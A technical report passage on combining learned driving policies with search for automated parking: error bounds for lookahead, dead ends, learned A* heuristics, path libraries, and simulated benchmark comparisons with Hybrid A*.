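A planner can get the policy's true values by simulating the policy to the end of the drive from each candidate situation. This takes time, and the number of simulations grows exponentially with the depth of the lookahead. Planners therefore often stop the simulation early, or skip it, and use a network's estimate instead, which weakens the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning for POMDP* (Bhattacharya, Badyal and colleagues, 2020) shows that the planner can then do worse than its policy, by at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the estimate of the policy's values.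 With γ = 0.95 and an error of 0.02, that limit is 0.8. If reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a loss of 0.8 would be most of the maximum possible return.

Deeper search reduces the damage. Let e be the largest error of the estimate, measured this time against the best achievable value. For lookahead of depth H, the loss compared with the best possible driving satisfies:

loss ≤ 2γ^H e / (1 − γ)

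Each part of the formula has a simple origin. The estimate enters only after H simulated steps, so the discount shrinks its error to γ^H e. The factor 2 covers the worst case, in which the estimate is too low for the best action and too high for the one that the planner picks. The division by 1 − γ allows for the same mistake at every step of the drive. Bertsekas (2022), in *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same bound, with α for the discount and ℓ for the depth. For γ = 0.95 and e = 0.02, it works out as follows:

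- At H = 1, the loss is at most 2 × 0.95 × 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.76.
- At H = 16, γ^H is 0.44, and the loss is at most 0.35.
- To bring the limit below 0.1, the search has to look 41 steps ahead.

With ten possible actions per step, there are 10⁴¹ sequences of 41 steps, so no planner can achieve this kind of safety by checking them all.

The formula is also less useful for a policy with dead ends, because a network trained alongside a policy learns that policy's values. Where the policy gets stuck, these are far below the best achievable value, so e is large even if the network has learned them perfectly. A refined bound in Bertsekas's lecture separates the network's error from the error caused by the policy's own failures. Simulating the policy for longer before using the network's estimate reduces the first error, but only deeper search over actions reduces the second, because a policy that loops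 will also loop in simulation.

The bound is usually far too pessimistic. Bertsekas calls it "overly conservative" and notes that, for problems with finitely many states, a small enough error causes no loss. This is because the planner only has to rank the actions correctly. With e = 0.02 and γ = 0.95, one-step lookahead misestimates each action's value by at most 0.019. If the best action leads the second-best by more than 0.038 in every state, the planner always picks it, even though the bound still allows a loss of 0.76.

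Hansson and Wahlberg (2026), in *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, also sharpen the analysis. They weight each error by how often the car visits the situations where it matters, so errors in situations it never comes near do not count. They also show that a planner with one-step lookahead always reaches its goal if every step costs 1 and its estimate of the remaining steps is off by less than half a step everywhere. On average, a drive that needs 20 steps takes at most 20.8 if the error is 0.02 steps, and at most 100 if it is 0.4.

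The car is guaranteed to arrive if its estimates of the steps left to the goal are all off by less than half a step, and this limit cannot be raised. In one counterexample, the car is at x, two steps from the goal, and can stay there or move to y, one step from the goal. If the estimate is 1.5 steps for both places, staying and moving look equally good, and the car may stay at x forever. In a 20-step drive, half a step is an error of 2.5%, and that accuracy is hard for a neural network to reach in poses that were rare in its training data. The condition is not necessary, though, and many planners with larger errors will still arrive.

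Bertsekas (2024) explains why lookahead often does much better than the worst case by treating one-step lookahead as one step of Newton's method, an equation-solving method that roughly squares a small error at each step. When the value estimate is close to optimal, halving its error therefore cuts the performance loss to about a quarter. This isn't guaranteed when the estimate is far from optimal, but deeper search widens the region where it holds. In a finite problem with discounting, a deep enough search picks the best action regardless of the estimate.

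Bertsekas's main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and other games. Its network can choose a move without searching, but the program plays much better when it searches. AlphaZero had an exact model because the rules of chess are fixed. A planner in traffic has no such model, so the size of the gain in chess is a poor guide to the gain for a driving policy that is already good.

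### A dead end in numbers

A small invented example shows how search can find a way out. From pose A, a car can move to B or C. From B it can only return to A, while the route through C, D and E reaches the goal in four actions. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, every other action earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.95, so the true Q-value of moving to C is 0.95³, or about 0.86. The network has learned this part of the car park badly and estimates 0.70 for moving to C, 0.72 for moving to B and 0.74 for returning from B to A.

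A policy that takes the action with the highest estimate goes to B, returns to A, and goes to B again, forever. A best-first search, which always explores the most promising untried move next, proceeds differently:

1. It puts both moves from A on a list, B with a score of 0.72 and C with 0.70.
2. It simulates the move to B and adds the move back to A, with a score of 0.74.
3. It simulates the move back to A. It has already visited A, so it discards the result.
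4. Only the move to C remains on the list. The search simulates it, continues through D and E, and reaches the goal.

After the search simulates six moves, the car drives to C without going to B. The network's estimates are just as wrong as before, and they make the search try B first, which uses up two simulated moves. The search succeeds because it keeps a record of having visited A. Without that record, the list would always contain a move with a score of 0.72 or 0.74, and the search would never try the move that scores 0.70.

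A search of fixed depth can do without the memory, but then it must look far enough ahead. Suppose that the network also estimates a value of 0.70 at C, D and E:

| Depth | Best sequence that starts with B | Sequence that starts with C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 × 0.74 = 0.70 | 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.95² × 0.72 = 0.65 | 0.95² × 0.70 = 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.95³ × 0.74 = 0.63 | 0.95³ × 0.70 = 0.60 |
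| 4 | 0.95⁴ × 0.72 = 0.59 | 0.86 (reaches the goal) |

At depths 1 to 3, the planner still chooses B and the car keeps looping. At depth 4, the planner reaches the goal in simulation, so the estimates no longer affect its choice.

Real poses almost never repeat exactly, so a search can only check approximately whether it has already visited one. Hybrid A* does this by grouping poses into cells and keeping a closed list of the cells it has expanded. If the cells are too coarse, the search may discard a pose that differs only slightly from an earlier one but would have led to a way out.

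Kesleman, Ten and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with A\*, and a Deep Heuristic*, built an early best-first search of this kind for driving at the company Imagry. Their network looked at a small image of the road and estimated Q-values for 35 combinations of steering and acceleration. The search kept a list of untried actions and always expanded the one with the highest sum of reward so far and estimated Q-value. With a tree of up to 5,500 situations, it collected about 50% of the theoretical maximum reward, compared with about 25% for the same network without a tree. Almost 85% of the tree was one unbranched sequence, so ten simulated situations would be enough to plan about eight steps ahead. These figures come from a few runs in a simple simulator the team wrote, and the search used an exact copy of that simulator as its model. The search did not merge repeated situations,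 so in the A-B-C example it could have circled between A and B. This matters much less on an open road, where the car keeps moving forward, than in a parking bay.

If a search merges repeated situations and there are finitely many of them, it eventually tries them all. A bad estimate then affects only how long the search takes and how good the first route it finds is. Ajanović, Beglerović and Lacević (2019), in *A novel approach to model exploration for value function learning*, also limit how much worse that route can be. They start from a simple estimate of the remaining distance that is never too high, and keep the learned estimate between it and ε times it. The resulting path is at most ε times as long as the shortest one. In tests on 100 random grids with a third of the cells blocked, the search explored fewer cells with the learned estimate than with the simple one, and even at ε =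 3.5 the paths were hardly longer.

### A maze that needs a deeper search

An experiment outside driving shows that the result can depend sharply on the amount of search. In *Branching Time Active Inference*, Champion, Bowman and Grześ (2021) studied a planner based on active inference, a theory of how brains choose actions. The planner grows a tree of possible futures, much as Monte Carlo tree search does, and prefers futures whose observations match those the designer has marked as desirable.

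In one experiment, a simulated rat had to find its way out of a maze. It could observe only its distance to the exit, counted in cells as if there were no walls, and it was set to prefer short distances. In one maze, every open cell next to the start was further from the exit by this measure, so the rat had to move away from the exit to reach it. A car faces the same difficulty when it must first pull forward, away from its parking bay. The rat never left the start in 100 simulations each with 10 and 15 expansions of the planner's search tree before each move. With 20 expansions, it reached the exit in all 100.

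Improvement was not gradual, because each additional expansion used computing time but brought no benefit until the tree was deep enough to show that the detour was better. Better guidance reduced the number of expansions needed. When the designers also marked which cells were desirable, which amounts to telling the planner about the walls, 15 expansions were enough. In two other mazes, 10 always sufficed. The mazes were tiny and the planner knew their layout exactly, so we can learn little about cars from the specific numbers. Still, the jump from 0 to 100% is a reason to be careful with driving tests in which search shows no benefit at a single, small time budget.

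### Detours longer than the horizon

Search fails most simply when it stops before reaching the benefit of a detour, as it did in the maze at 10 and 15 expansions. In traffic, for instance, a car stuck behind a double-parked van may have to wait six seconds for a gap in the oncoming lane and then take four more to overtake. A search that looks four seconds ahead finds only the drawbacks of pulling out. Unless its value estimate rewards the car for being in a good position to overtake, the search will favor staying behind the van at every step.

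A search that looks too few steps ahead can also lead a car into a trap. Champion and colleagues built a task with two paths that look equally good at first, but one ends after a fixed number of steps, and every action from there leads to something bad. In the hardest version the bad path is seven steps long, so the planner has to look eight steps ahead. With seven actions per step, that gives 5,764,801 sequences, and a planner that stored all of them ran out of memory on a laptop with 16 gigabytes. With 10 or 15 expansions, the tree search chose correctly in about half of its runs, no better than choosing a path at random. With 20 expansions it always chose correctly. Twenty were enough because most of the actions were obviously bad and the search dropped them at once. Driving is often similar, since most combinations of steering and acceleration leave the lane or hit something.

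### Priors that starve the right branch

Search usually reaches such depths by using a learned prior to choose which branches to try first. This creates a problem specific to dead ends, where a prior that comes from the policy will give the right action a low probability.

AlphaGo's rule for choosing a branch, in the form that Champion and colleagues give, is:

score = q + C · P / (1 + N)

Here P is the action's prior probability, and q, N and C mean the same as in the standard rule from the first section, except that in AlphaGo C grows with the square root of the total number of simulations. P multiplies the whole exploration bonus, so if P is zero, the bonus stays zero however long the search runs.

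Suppose C equals the square root of the number of simulations, and the policy's top-ranked action has a prior of 0.9 and an average result that stays 0.1 above the value the search assigns to untried actions. The search first tries the right action after about 30 simulations if its prior is 0.05, but after about 12,000 if its prior is 0.001. In the second case, a planner with time for a few hundred simulations will never try the action, and the car will stay stuck just as it would without search. Similarly, a prior learned from cautious driving can keep the search from testing a bolder move that would have been safe.

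Developers can avoid this by giving every action a minimum probability, but the search then wastes some simulations on poor actions in the many situations where the policy was right. The standard rule, which has no prior, tries every action at least once. With 35 actions per step, this quickly uses up a small simulation budget.

### Wrong predictions of other drivers

So far the search has had an exact model. If the model is wrong, lookahead is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the policy. Suppose a car wants to turn left in front of an oncoming vehicle. Waiting is worth 0.4. Turning is worth 1 if the other driver slows down and −4 if not. The model predicts that drivers slow down 90% of the time, so turning looks worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4, or 0.5, and the search chooses it. If real drivers slow down only 60% of the time, turning is actually worth −1. A policy that had learned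 to wait from experience with real drivers would do better without the search.

The model can also make the opposite error and assume that other drivers never make room. A search in dense traffic will then find no safe moment to merge, and the car will wait at the end of the slip road even though someone would have let a human driver in.

Longer horizons make a wrong model more harmful, because each simulated step starts from the errors of the one before. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a bound that includes this effect, and *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) writes it out in full:

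loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ^H) · [C + p/2 + γ^H e]

C = m · (R · Σ tγ^t + γ^H · H · V), with the sum running from t = 0 to H − 1

In this formula, m is the largest difference between the model's probabilities for the next situation and the real ones. R and V are the largest possible reward and value, and p is how far the search falls short of the best sequence under its own model. The last term, which comes from the value estimate, shrinks as H grows, but C at first grows with H.

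With γ = 0.95, e = 0.02, a perfect search, and R and V both equal to 1, the two effects balance at a moderate depth. For a model error of 0.1%, the bound falls from 0.80 at H = 1 to 0.24 at H = 7, then rises to 0.31 at H = 16. For a model error of 1%, the bound is lowest at H = 2, where it is still 0.94. These are again worst cases, but they show why a planner may do better with a shorter horizon in traffic than in an empty car park.

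With a perfect model, this formula gives 0.03 at H = 16, about a tenth of the 0.35 above. The smaller figure is easy to derive for a car that carries out all H planned steps before replanning, because the value estimate then affects only one decision in every H. Driving planners normally replan at every step, so the larger figure is safer to use for them.

Many planners also deliberately simplify the model by predicting a single typical behaviour for each other car. Hansson and Wahlberg show that the resulting error adds to the error of the value estimate. In their step-counting problem, arrival is guaranteed only if the two errors total less than half a step. Bertsekas recommends averaging over the possible behaviours for the first step, where the car has to commit, and assuming typical behaviour for the rest of the horizon.

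### Flawed rewards

Search looks for the actions with the highest total reward, so if the reward is wrong, a better search finds the wrong actions more reliably. Suppose that parking earns 100, each change between forward and reverse subtracts 30, and standing still scores 0. Parking in a narrow bay that needs four changes of direction then earns at most −20, so the best plan is to stay outside, even with a deeper search, a perfect model or a well-chosen prior. The same problem arises with the reward in the last section that punished collisions and gave nothing for progress.

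A trained policy may even do better than the search here. Training is imperfect, so a policy might still enter the narrow bay because entering worked in the wider bays it encountered more often. A thorough search at run time would override this choice and leave the car outside.

Other bad habits, such as waiting at green lights, come from the learned values rather than the reward. A search that simulated one second of driving and then used these values would also wait, but one that simulated competent driving for long enough would set off.

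## How does a planner search with past experience as its guide?

A search finds a route sooner if it tries the right actions early, and a planner can use similar problems it has already solved to decide which actions to try first. In one approach, the planner stores the paths it found earlier, retrieves one that roughly fits the new problem and repairs the parts that no longer work. In the other, developers train a neural network on many earlier problems and use its output as the heuristic, the estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. A stored path is exact but fits only similar problems, and the library of paths grows with use. A network stays the same size and gives an estimate for any pose, but the estimate may be wrong.

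### Storing paths and repairing them

Most planners with stored paths are for robot arms and humanoids, where planning one movement from scratch can take many seconds. In 2012, Berenson, Abbeel and Goldberg, in *A Robot Path Planning Framework that Learns from Experience*, introduced the Lightning framework. It starts two planners at the same time, takes whichever path is ready first and stops the other planner. One of them plans from scratch. The other works from the library:

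1. Find the ten stored paths whose ends lie closest to the new start and goal, and join each to the new start and goal with straight lines.
2. Check these ten paths against the present obstacles, and choose the one with the fewest colliding poses.
3. Keep the parts of that path that are still free. Bridge each gap by growing random search trees from both sides until they meet.

In simulation, a two-armed robot had to reach into a cluttered kitchen cupboard. Planning from scratch took 12.2 seconds on average, while the library planner took 0.93 seconds with its largest library. The cupboard never changed shape, so old paths into it needed only small repairs around the new clutter. The gain was much smaller for a surgical robot passing a needle from one arm to the other. The library planner was faster in only 58% of those cases, because many were so easy that looking up a path took longer than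 planning one.

Lightning's library keeps growing because it stores many nearly identical paths. In *Experience-Based Planning with Sparse Roadmap Spanners*, Coleman, Şucan and colleagues (2014) merged the stored paths into a single sparse graph. Their planner, Thunder, adds a pose to the graph only if the pose covers a new area, connects two separate parts or makes a route noticeably shorter. For a new problem, it runs A* over the graph and checks only the resulting path for collisions. If part of that path now hits something, Thunder disables that part and searches again.

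Coleman and colleagues gave a simulated humanoid 10,000 problems in five environments. By the end, Thunder's graph took up 235 kilobytes and Lightning's library took up 19,373. Thunder solved 96.7% of the problems from memory, compared with 46.9% for Lightning, and was about ten times as fast as Lightning and 12.3 times as fast as planning from scratch. However, Thunder takes 1.41 seconds to add a path, compared with 0.013 for Lightning, although this can happen in the background. Thunder may also keep using an old detour after an obstacle is gone, because it retrieves the detour before the from-scratch planner can find the shorter path.

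Stored paths can also influence an ordinary search without dictating the result. Phillips, Cohen and colleagues (2012), in *E-Graphs*, collect earlier solutions in an Experience Graph and change the heuristic so that the search prefers to travel along it:

h_E(s₀) = min Σ min{ε·h(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁), c(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)}

The outer minimum runs over all sequences of poses from s₀ to the goal. The term h is the usual heuristic between two poses, c is the cost of travelling between them along stored paths, and ε is a factor of at least 1 that penalises leaving the stored paths. Suppose the goal is 10 metres away in a straight line, and a 14-metre stored path begins 2 metres from the robot and ends 1 metre from the goal. With ε = 1, the direct estimate of 10 is lower than the stored-path estimate of 2 + 14 + 1 = 17, so the search does not use the stored path. With ε = 10, the direct estimate rises to 100 and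 the stored-path estimate to 20 + 14 + 10 = 44, so the search is guided towards the stored path.

All the ordinary moves remain available, so the search still finds a route whenever one exists. With the settings that Phillips and colleagues used, the route's cost is at most 20 times the optimum. They tested the method on a robot moving objects in a simulated warehouse, after 45 practice problems. They compared it with weighted A*, a version of A* that inflates its heuristic to finish sooner, set to guarantee the same limit on route cost. In four of five sets of 100 problems, the method was on average 17 to 24 times as fast. The fifth set averaged 225 times, apparently because of a few extreme cases. The Experience Graph routes were longer, and the reported figures imply that their cost was about 1.6 times that of the weighted A* routes. Similar problems produce similar routes, which makes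 the robot easier to predict. Phillips and colleagues also show that human demonstrations can be added to the graph.

Attali, Telagi and colleagues (2025), in *Path Database Guidance for Motion Planning*, use the length of stored paths as a heuristic in environments that differ from one problem to the next. They criticise Lightning for choosing a path mainly by its endpoints. If no single stored path gets through all the narrow passages, repairing one is about as hard as solving the original problem. Their planner instead consults the library throughout the search. It estimates the remaining cost from a pose as the distance to a nearby stored path plus the length of the rest of that path. When it finds that part of a path is blocked, it deletes the path up to that point. In a test with eight gaps that changed position, it took 0.15 seconds on average, compared with 2.70 for Lightning and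 0.65 for the best planner without a library. For an arm reaching into shelves, it was barely faster than the best planner without a library, at 1.24 seconds against 1.28.

Retrieving stored paths is fastest when almost nothing in the environment changes. *CoAd* (Shiyas, Zhong and Chamzas, 2026) divides the possible positions of an object a robot has to grasp into a finite set of cells. It stores paths for some cells and adapts them to the others, which made the library up to 95% smaller. Finding a path takes as little as 0.05 milliseconds, and the time does not grow with the size of the library. The method depends on the rest of the workspace staying fixed, which might be true of a delivery depot but not of a public car park.

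Lightning and Thunder also do not transfer directly to cars, because both connect poses with straight lines and a car cannot move sideways. Coleman and colleagues leave robots with this kind of restriction to future work. Alternatively, a learned policy can produce a drivable path for the case at hand. In *NeuralParker*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a policy that builds the route from drivable arcs. After each arc that leaves the car within 90° of the target's heading, their planner also tests 81 smooth curves to the target and takes the best one that hits nothing and is not too tight for the car.

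### Learning which pose to explore next

Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Scherer (2017), in *Learning Heuristic Search via Imitation*, put the experience into a network. They argue that a more accurate estimate of the remaining distance does not necessarily shorten a search, because even a small error can make it explore a large area. Their method, SAIL, therefore trains a network to choose which pose to explore next:

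1. Take a training map and work backwards from the goal to compute the exact remaining cost from every cell. This is quick because the whole map is available during training. The result is an *oracle*, which always knows the best cell to explore.
2. Run a search on the same map, with a mixture of the oracle and the current network choosing the cells.
3. At random moments, record what the search has discovered so far, together with the exact remaining cost of one cell that it could explore next.
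4. Retrain the network on all the records and repeat, 15 times in their experiments.

On a new map, the network receives only what the search has discovered, summarised in 17 numbers such as the distance to the goal and the position of the nearest known obstacle. It has to infer the rest from the kind of maps it saw in training. After training on maps with a *bug trap*, a pocket that is closed on the side facing the goal, the network detected when the search had run into one and steered it in other directions, whereas a search guided by straight-line distance fills the pocket before it looks elsewhere.

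The mixture in step 2 means the network also trains on the results of its own poor choices. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a variant in which the oracle chose every cell during training, and it did worse in all eight environments. In walls with alternating gaps, SAIL's search effort was 0.039 and the variant's was 0.432, relative to 1 for ordinary A*.

On maps with a single bug trap, SAIL scored 0.158, only slightly better than the 0.184 of a search guided by straight-line distance and well behind the 0.057 of an evolutionary training method. Training the same kind of network by Q-learning did no better than A* in five of the eight environments. Bhardwaj and colleagues say a major limitation of SAIL is that it ignores the quality of the path. It learns to reach the goal with few explorations, so in a car park it could produce a long route with many changes of direction.

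### Turning a Q-value into a distance

Bernhard, Gieselmann and colleagues (2018), in *Experience-Based Heuristic Search*, combined a trained driving policy with Hybrid A*. They attributed long planning times in some scenes to the two standard heuristics. One ignores obstacles and the other ignores the turning circle, so they may lead the search towards contradictory poses. A Q-network that has learned to park accounts for both obstacles and the turning circle, because it learned from driving a simulated car among obstacles. However, it outputs expected rewards, whereas Hybrid A* needs a cost.

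Their solution depends on a very simple reward. The car receives R_goal for the action that takes it into the goal, and 0 for every other action. Suppose that the car is in pose s₀, that action a takes it to s₁, and that it then needs L more actions to reach the goal. Each Q-value is the reward received plus γ times the best Q-value in the next pose, so:

Q(s₀, a) = 0 + γ·max Q(s₁, ·) = 0 + γ·(0 + γ·max Q(s₂, ·)) = … = γ^L · R_goal

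The only thing that reduces the value is the discount, which applies once per remaining action. Solving for L gives the number of actions left, and multiplying by the cost c of one motion segment gives the heuristic for s₁:

h(s₁) = log_γ(Q(s₀, a) / R_goal) · c

The parking network used γ = 0.95 and R_goal = 1. If it outputs a Q-value of 0.60 for an action, then L = ln 0.60 / ln 0.95 = −0.511 / −0.0513, or about 10 steps. The simulated car drives at 3 metres per second and chooses a new action every 0.2 seconds, so it travels 0.6 metres per step and the estimated remaining distance is about 6 metres.

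This conversion would not work with a richer reward. The parking reward from Tao and colleagues in the first section penalises every step and every change between forward and reverse, so the same Q-value could belong to a short manoeuvre with several changes of direction or to a longer one without any. The formula also requires every segment to have the same cost, so the heuristic cannot make the search avoid reversing.

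Experience-Based Heuristic Search changes only the part of Hybrid A* that explores a pose:

1. Convert the pose into the network's input. For parking, this is 16 numbers: the position and heading of the car, those of the goal, and whether each of eight bays is occupied.
2. Run the network once. It outputs a Q-value for each of the ten actions, which are five steering angles, forwards or in reverse.
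3. Simulate each action for 0.2 seconds, and discard any that would hit an obstacle.
4. Give each remaining new pose the score f = g + log_γ(Q / R_goal) · c, where g is the cost of the drive so far.
5. Add these poses to the open list, and let Hybrid A* continue with the lowest score.

One pass through the network gives the heuristic for all ten new poses, while a network that estimated state values would have to evaluate each pose. The collision check in step 3 uses the real obstacles, including any missing from the network's input. The network can therefore slow the search or lead it to a longer route, but it cannot make the search accept a path that hits a known obstacle.

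### Following the policy and leaving it

The score f makes the search follow the policy where the policy works. Suppose the best action from the starting pose has a Q-value of 0.60 and the next best 0.55. Their estimated remaining distances are 6.0 and 7.0 metres. Adding 0.6 metres for the segment gives scores of 6.6 and 7.6. If the estimates are accurate, each further segment along the policy's route adds 0.6 to g and takes 0.6 off h. The score stays at 6.6, so the search reaches the goal without exploring the alternative. This takes little more computation than simulating the policy.

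Now suppose that the starting pose is a dead end and the policy moves the vehicle back and forth. The estimate stays at 6.0 metres while g grows with every move, so the scores along the loop are 6.6, 7.2 and 7.8. The alternative's score of 7.6 is then the lowest, so the search expands it next. Because g keeps growing, the search leaves the loop even if the poses differ enough that the closed list doesn't reject them as repeats.

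The size of the estimates, as well as their order, affects how soon the search gives up on a bad route and how closely it follows a good one. If h falls by only 0.5 metres per segment on a good route, the score rises by 0.1 metres each time, and after ten segments the search begins to explore alternatives that are a metre worse. This would not affect a policy driving alone, which only needs the best action to have the highest Q-value.

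Bernhard and colleagues measured this difference on a second task, in which the car pulls out onto a curved road. They trained three networks with different settings. Driving alone, the networks reached the goal in 97.2%, 99.0% and 97.8% of cases. Their errors remaining after training, relative to the reward for reaching the goal, were 249%, 6.8% and 16.4%, respectively. The network with the largest error estimated the distance between successive poses accurately but the total distance to the goal poorly. Success rate alone could not establish which network was the best heuristic, so they also compared the networks' estimates with the actual number of steps and chose the network with the 6.8% error.

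### When the estimate is too high

A* is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost route only if the heuristic is *admissible*, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining cost. The learned estimate may not be admissible. It is too high wherever the network's Q-value is too low, for instance in poses that were rare in training, or where training never found the shorter of two routes.

Suppose one route has 6 metres to go and another has 8. The network rates the longer one correctly but gives the shorter one a Q-value of 0.45, which converts to an estimate of 9.3 metres, instead of the correct 0.60. If both routes have the same cost so far, the search follows the longer one to the goal and stops without exploring the shorter one.

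Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, prove a limit on this loss. If A* may explore a position again after finding a shorter way to it, its route is longer than the best route by at most the largest overestimate along the best route. In the example, the overestimate is 3.3 metres and the loss 2 metres. Overestimates elsewhere do not lengthen the route, because they only steer the search away from places it does not need. Hybrid A* normally keeps one pose per cell and does not reopen cells, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. Futuhi and Sturtevant also change the training to penalise overestimates, which reduced them to about one in a million positions on sub-problems of the Rubik's Cube. Their training data contained the exact distance for every position, which nobody has for a car among arbitrary obstacles.

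Capping the learned value, as Ajanović, Beglerović and Lacević did in the grid experiments of the previous section, also limits the loss. *Safe learning-based optimal motion planning for automated driving* (Ajanović, Lacević and colleagues, 2018) had earlier proposed such a cap for urban traffic, based on a classical estimate that ignores moving vehicles. It also proposes training the heuristic on complete searches of random scenes, with an infinite cost for every situation that leads only to collisions. However, the cap reduces that infinite cost to a fixed multiple of the classical estimate, so the heuristic can't rule out a fatal branch. The paper is preliminary and has no test results.

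Q-learning also tends to err in the other direction. It repeatedly takes the highest of several noisy estimates, so its values drift upwards and the resulting distances are too short. This makes the search explore more, but it does not make the route longer. Bernhard and colleagues reduced the drift with double Q-learning, in which one network chooses the best next action and another estimates its value.

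### Long distances and values below zero

The logarithm makes errors in the Q-value more serious the further the car is from the goal. With γ = 0.95 and segments of 0.6 metres, a Q-value that is 0.02 too low has these effects:

| Steps to the goal | Correct Q-value | Steps estimated with Q too low by 0.02 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.599 | 10.7 | 0.4 m |
| 40 | 0.129 | 43.3 | 2.0 m |
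| 80 | 0.017 | none, because Q is negative | undefined |

At 80 steps, or 48 metres, the correct value is smaller than the error. A higher discount factor would keep the values distinct over longer distances, but Bernhard and colleagues note that it also increases the upward drift.

The last row shows the other problem with the formula, which takes a logarithm and so needs a positive number. Under the simple reward, a Q-value of zero means that the car never reaches the goal, so the distance is infinite, while a negative value has no meaning. A network can still output one. The derivation assumes a reward of 0 for everything except reaching the goal, but Bernhard and colleagues gave −1 for a collision during training, and the output of their parking network ranged from −1 to 1. In their experiments, the correct Q-value of an action was therefore negative if a collision was unavoidable after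 it.

Their algorithm has no rule for such values. It would be safer to replace any value below, say, 0.001 with 0.001 than to treat it as an infinite distance and drop the action. If the network was mistaken, dropping the action might remove the only way out of a dead end. With the replacement, the formula gives about 81 metres, so the search keeps the action but tries it late.

Agostinelli, Shmakov and colleagues (2021), in *A\* Search Without Expansions*, avoid the logarithm by using a training target that counts each step as 1, without discounting. The Q-value of an action is then the estimated number of steps to the goal, including the action itself, and an error of two steps is the same size at any distance from the goal. They also put untried actions on the open list with their Q-values and simulate each one only when the search selects it. Step 3 of Experience-Based Heuristic Search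 instead simulates all ten actions, although the search may never return to most of them.

They tested the method on the Rubik's Cube. When they increased the number of available moves 157-fold by adding combinations of turns, computing time rose less than fourfold. With this larger set of moves, the method was up to 129 times as fast as an A* search that evaluated every new position separately. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) includes this kind of search, so developers don't have to write it from scratch. The method could save considerable computing time in driving, because checking a simulated movement for collisions takes more work than turning a cube. However, an action that ends in a collision has no finite number of steps to the goal, so training would need to set a maximum number of steps for such cases.

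### The original parking tests

The simulated car park measured 20 by 20 metres and had two rows of four bays facing each other. The car started between the rows, at any angle, and had to park forwards or backwards in a given bay. Bernhard and colleagues trained the network on about 60,000 combinations of start and goal, beginning with demonstrations by Hybrid A*, because random exploration would rarely have reached the reward. The test set was just as large and used starting poses between those in training.

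Driving alone, the Q-network reached the goal in 94.1% of the test cases, ran out of steps in 4.3% and collided in 1.6%. The paper is inconsistent, because it describes the failure rate in the test as equal to that in training but gives a success rate of 90% at the end of training. Some of the gap may come from the random actions that the car takes to explore during training. Bernhard and colleagues attribute the cases with too many steps to the policy getting trapped in local minima, called dead ends in this report.

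They then drew 1,000 test cases from each of the three groups and compared the Q-network, the combined search and Hybrid A*. The combined search solved every sampled case that the Q-network had failed. With no failures in 1,000 cases, its true failure rate in each group is probably below about 0.3%. But it took longer than Hybrid A* on these cases, so the learned heuristic slowed the search where the policy failed. On the cases the Q-network could solve, both the network and the combined search were much faster than Hybrid A*.

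Over the whole test set, the median planning time was 60% below that of Hybrid A*. Because 94.1% of cases were in the easy group, the median barely reflects the difficult ones. It would have changed little even if the search had taken a full minute on each of the policy's failures. The slowest cases matter for a car that has to plan within a fixed time.

Bernhard and colleagues also report four individual scenes. In each pair, the first figure is for the combined search and the second for Hybrid A*:

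| Scene | Planning time | Search iterations | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse parking, as in training | 0.5 s / 4.5 s | 457 / 131,602 | 23.9 m / 24.3 m |
| Parking with an unseen obstacle | 0.2 s / 3.9 s | 137 / 132,682 | 26.6 m / 16.9 m |
| Pulling out of a parallel space onto a curved road | 5.2 s / 8.1 s | 503 / 1,630 | 9.0 m / 9.0 m |
| Pulling out backwards onto a curved road | 3.2 s / 13.8 s | 227 / 1,954 | 12.0 m / 9.0 m |

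In the two parking scenes, the learned heuristic cut the number of iterations by factors of about 300 and 1,000. The time fell by much less because each iteration took roughly 30 to 50 times as long, since it ran the network on an ordinary processor and passed the result between two programming languages. If the search had needed a thirtieth as many iterations as Hybrid A*, it would have saved little or no time. This probably explains why it was slower in cases where the policy failed, where the estimates are least reliable and the search has to try more alternatives.

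In the scene with the unseen obstacle, the network had no information about that obstacle because its input describes only the eight bays. The collision check kept the search from driving through it, and the network's estimates were still useful enough to find a way around in 0.2 seconds. But the path was 57% longer than the one Hybrid A* found. If the limit proved by Futuhi and Sturtevant held here, the learned heuristic must have been at least 9.7 metres too high somewhere on the best route, probably because the obstacle forced the search into poses that the policy had rarely visited in training.

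The comparison also makes Hybrid A* look slower than it needs to be. Bernhard and colleagues switched off the direct curve to the goal, which often ends a search early, because they reasoned that both methods would benefit from it. They also left out the heuristic that measures the distance to the goal around obstacles, because it had worsened the results in their experiment. Planning times of around four seconds are far longer than those of Junior's planner ten years earlier. Some of the 60% might therefore disappear against a better-tuned search. The quality of this baseline does not affect the finding that the search solved all the sampled failures.

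The scenes were all static, and the car park's layout never changed. The test starts lay between the points of a training grid spaced at 0.3 metres and 30°, so the 94.1% measures how well the network interpolates between training cases. With only a yes or no for each bay, the network also could not have represented a narrower bay or a badly parked car. *HOPE* (2024) tested the method independently on more varied parking spaces and found its success rate nearly 30% above that of Hybrid A* in difficult parallel parking.

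## Does search still rescue the policy in tighter and more varied parking spaces?

In 2018, Experience-Based Heuristic Search (Hybrid A* with a learned heuristic) solved every sampled case in which its policy had failed in one simulated car park. It did less well when other researchers tested it in narrower spaces and more varied layouts. Since then, researchers building the most successful parking planners have focused mostly on training the policy, and they usually add a short check or correction at run time instead of a full search.

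### Harder tests for the 2018 method

*HOPE*, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, sorts parking tasks by how much room they leave. For a 4.6-metre car, a parallel space is at least 1.15 metres longer than the car at the normal level, 0.92 metres at the complex level and 0.6 metres at the extreme level. A perpendicular bay is at least 0.85 metres wider than the car at the normal level and 0.4 metres at the complex level. The paper also includes 253 scenes rebuilt from drone recordings of a real car park, all with perpendicular bays. Each planner attempted 2,000 tasks per category. The table shows the success rates in percent. PPO and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) are policies that drive without any help.

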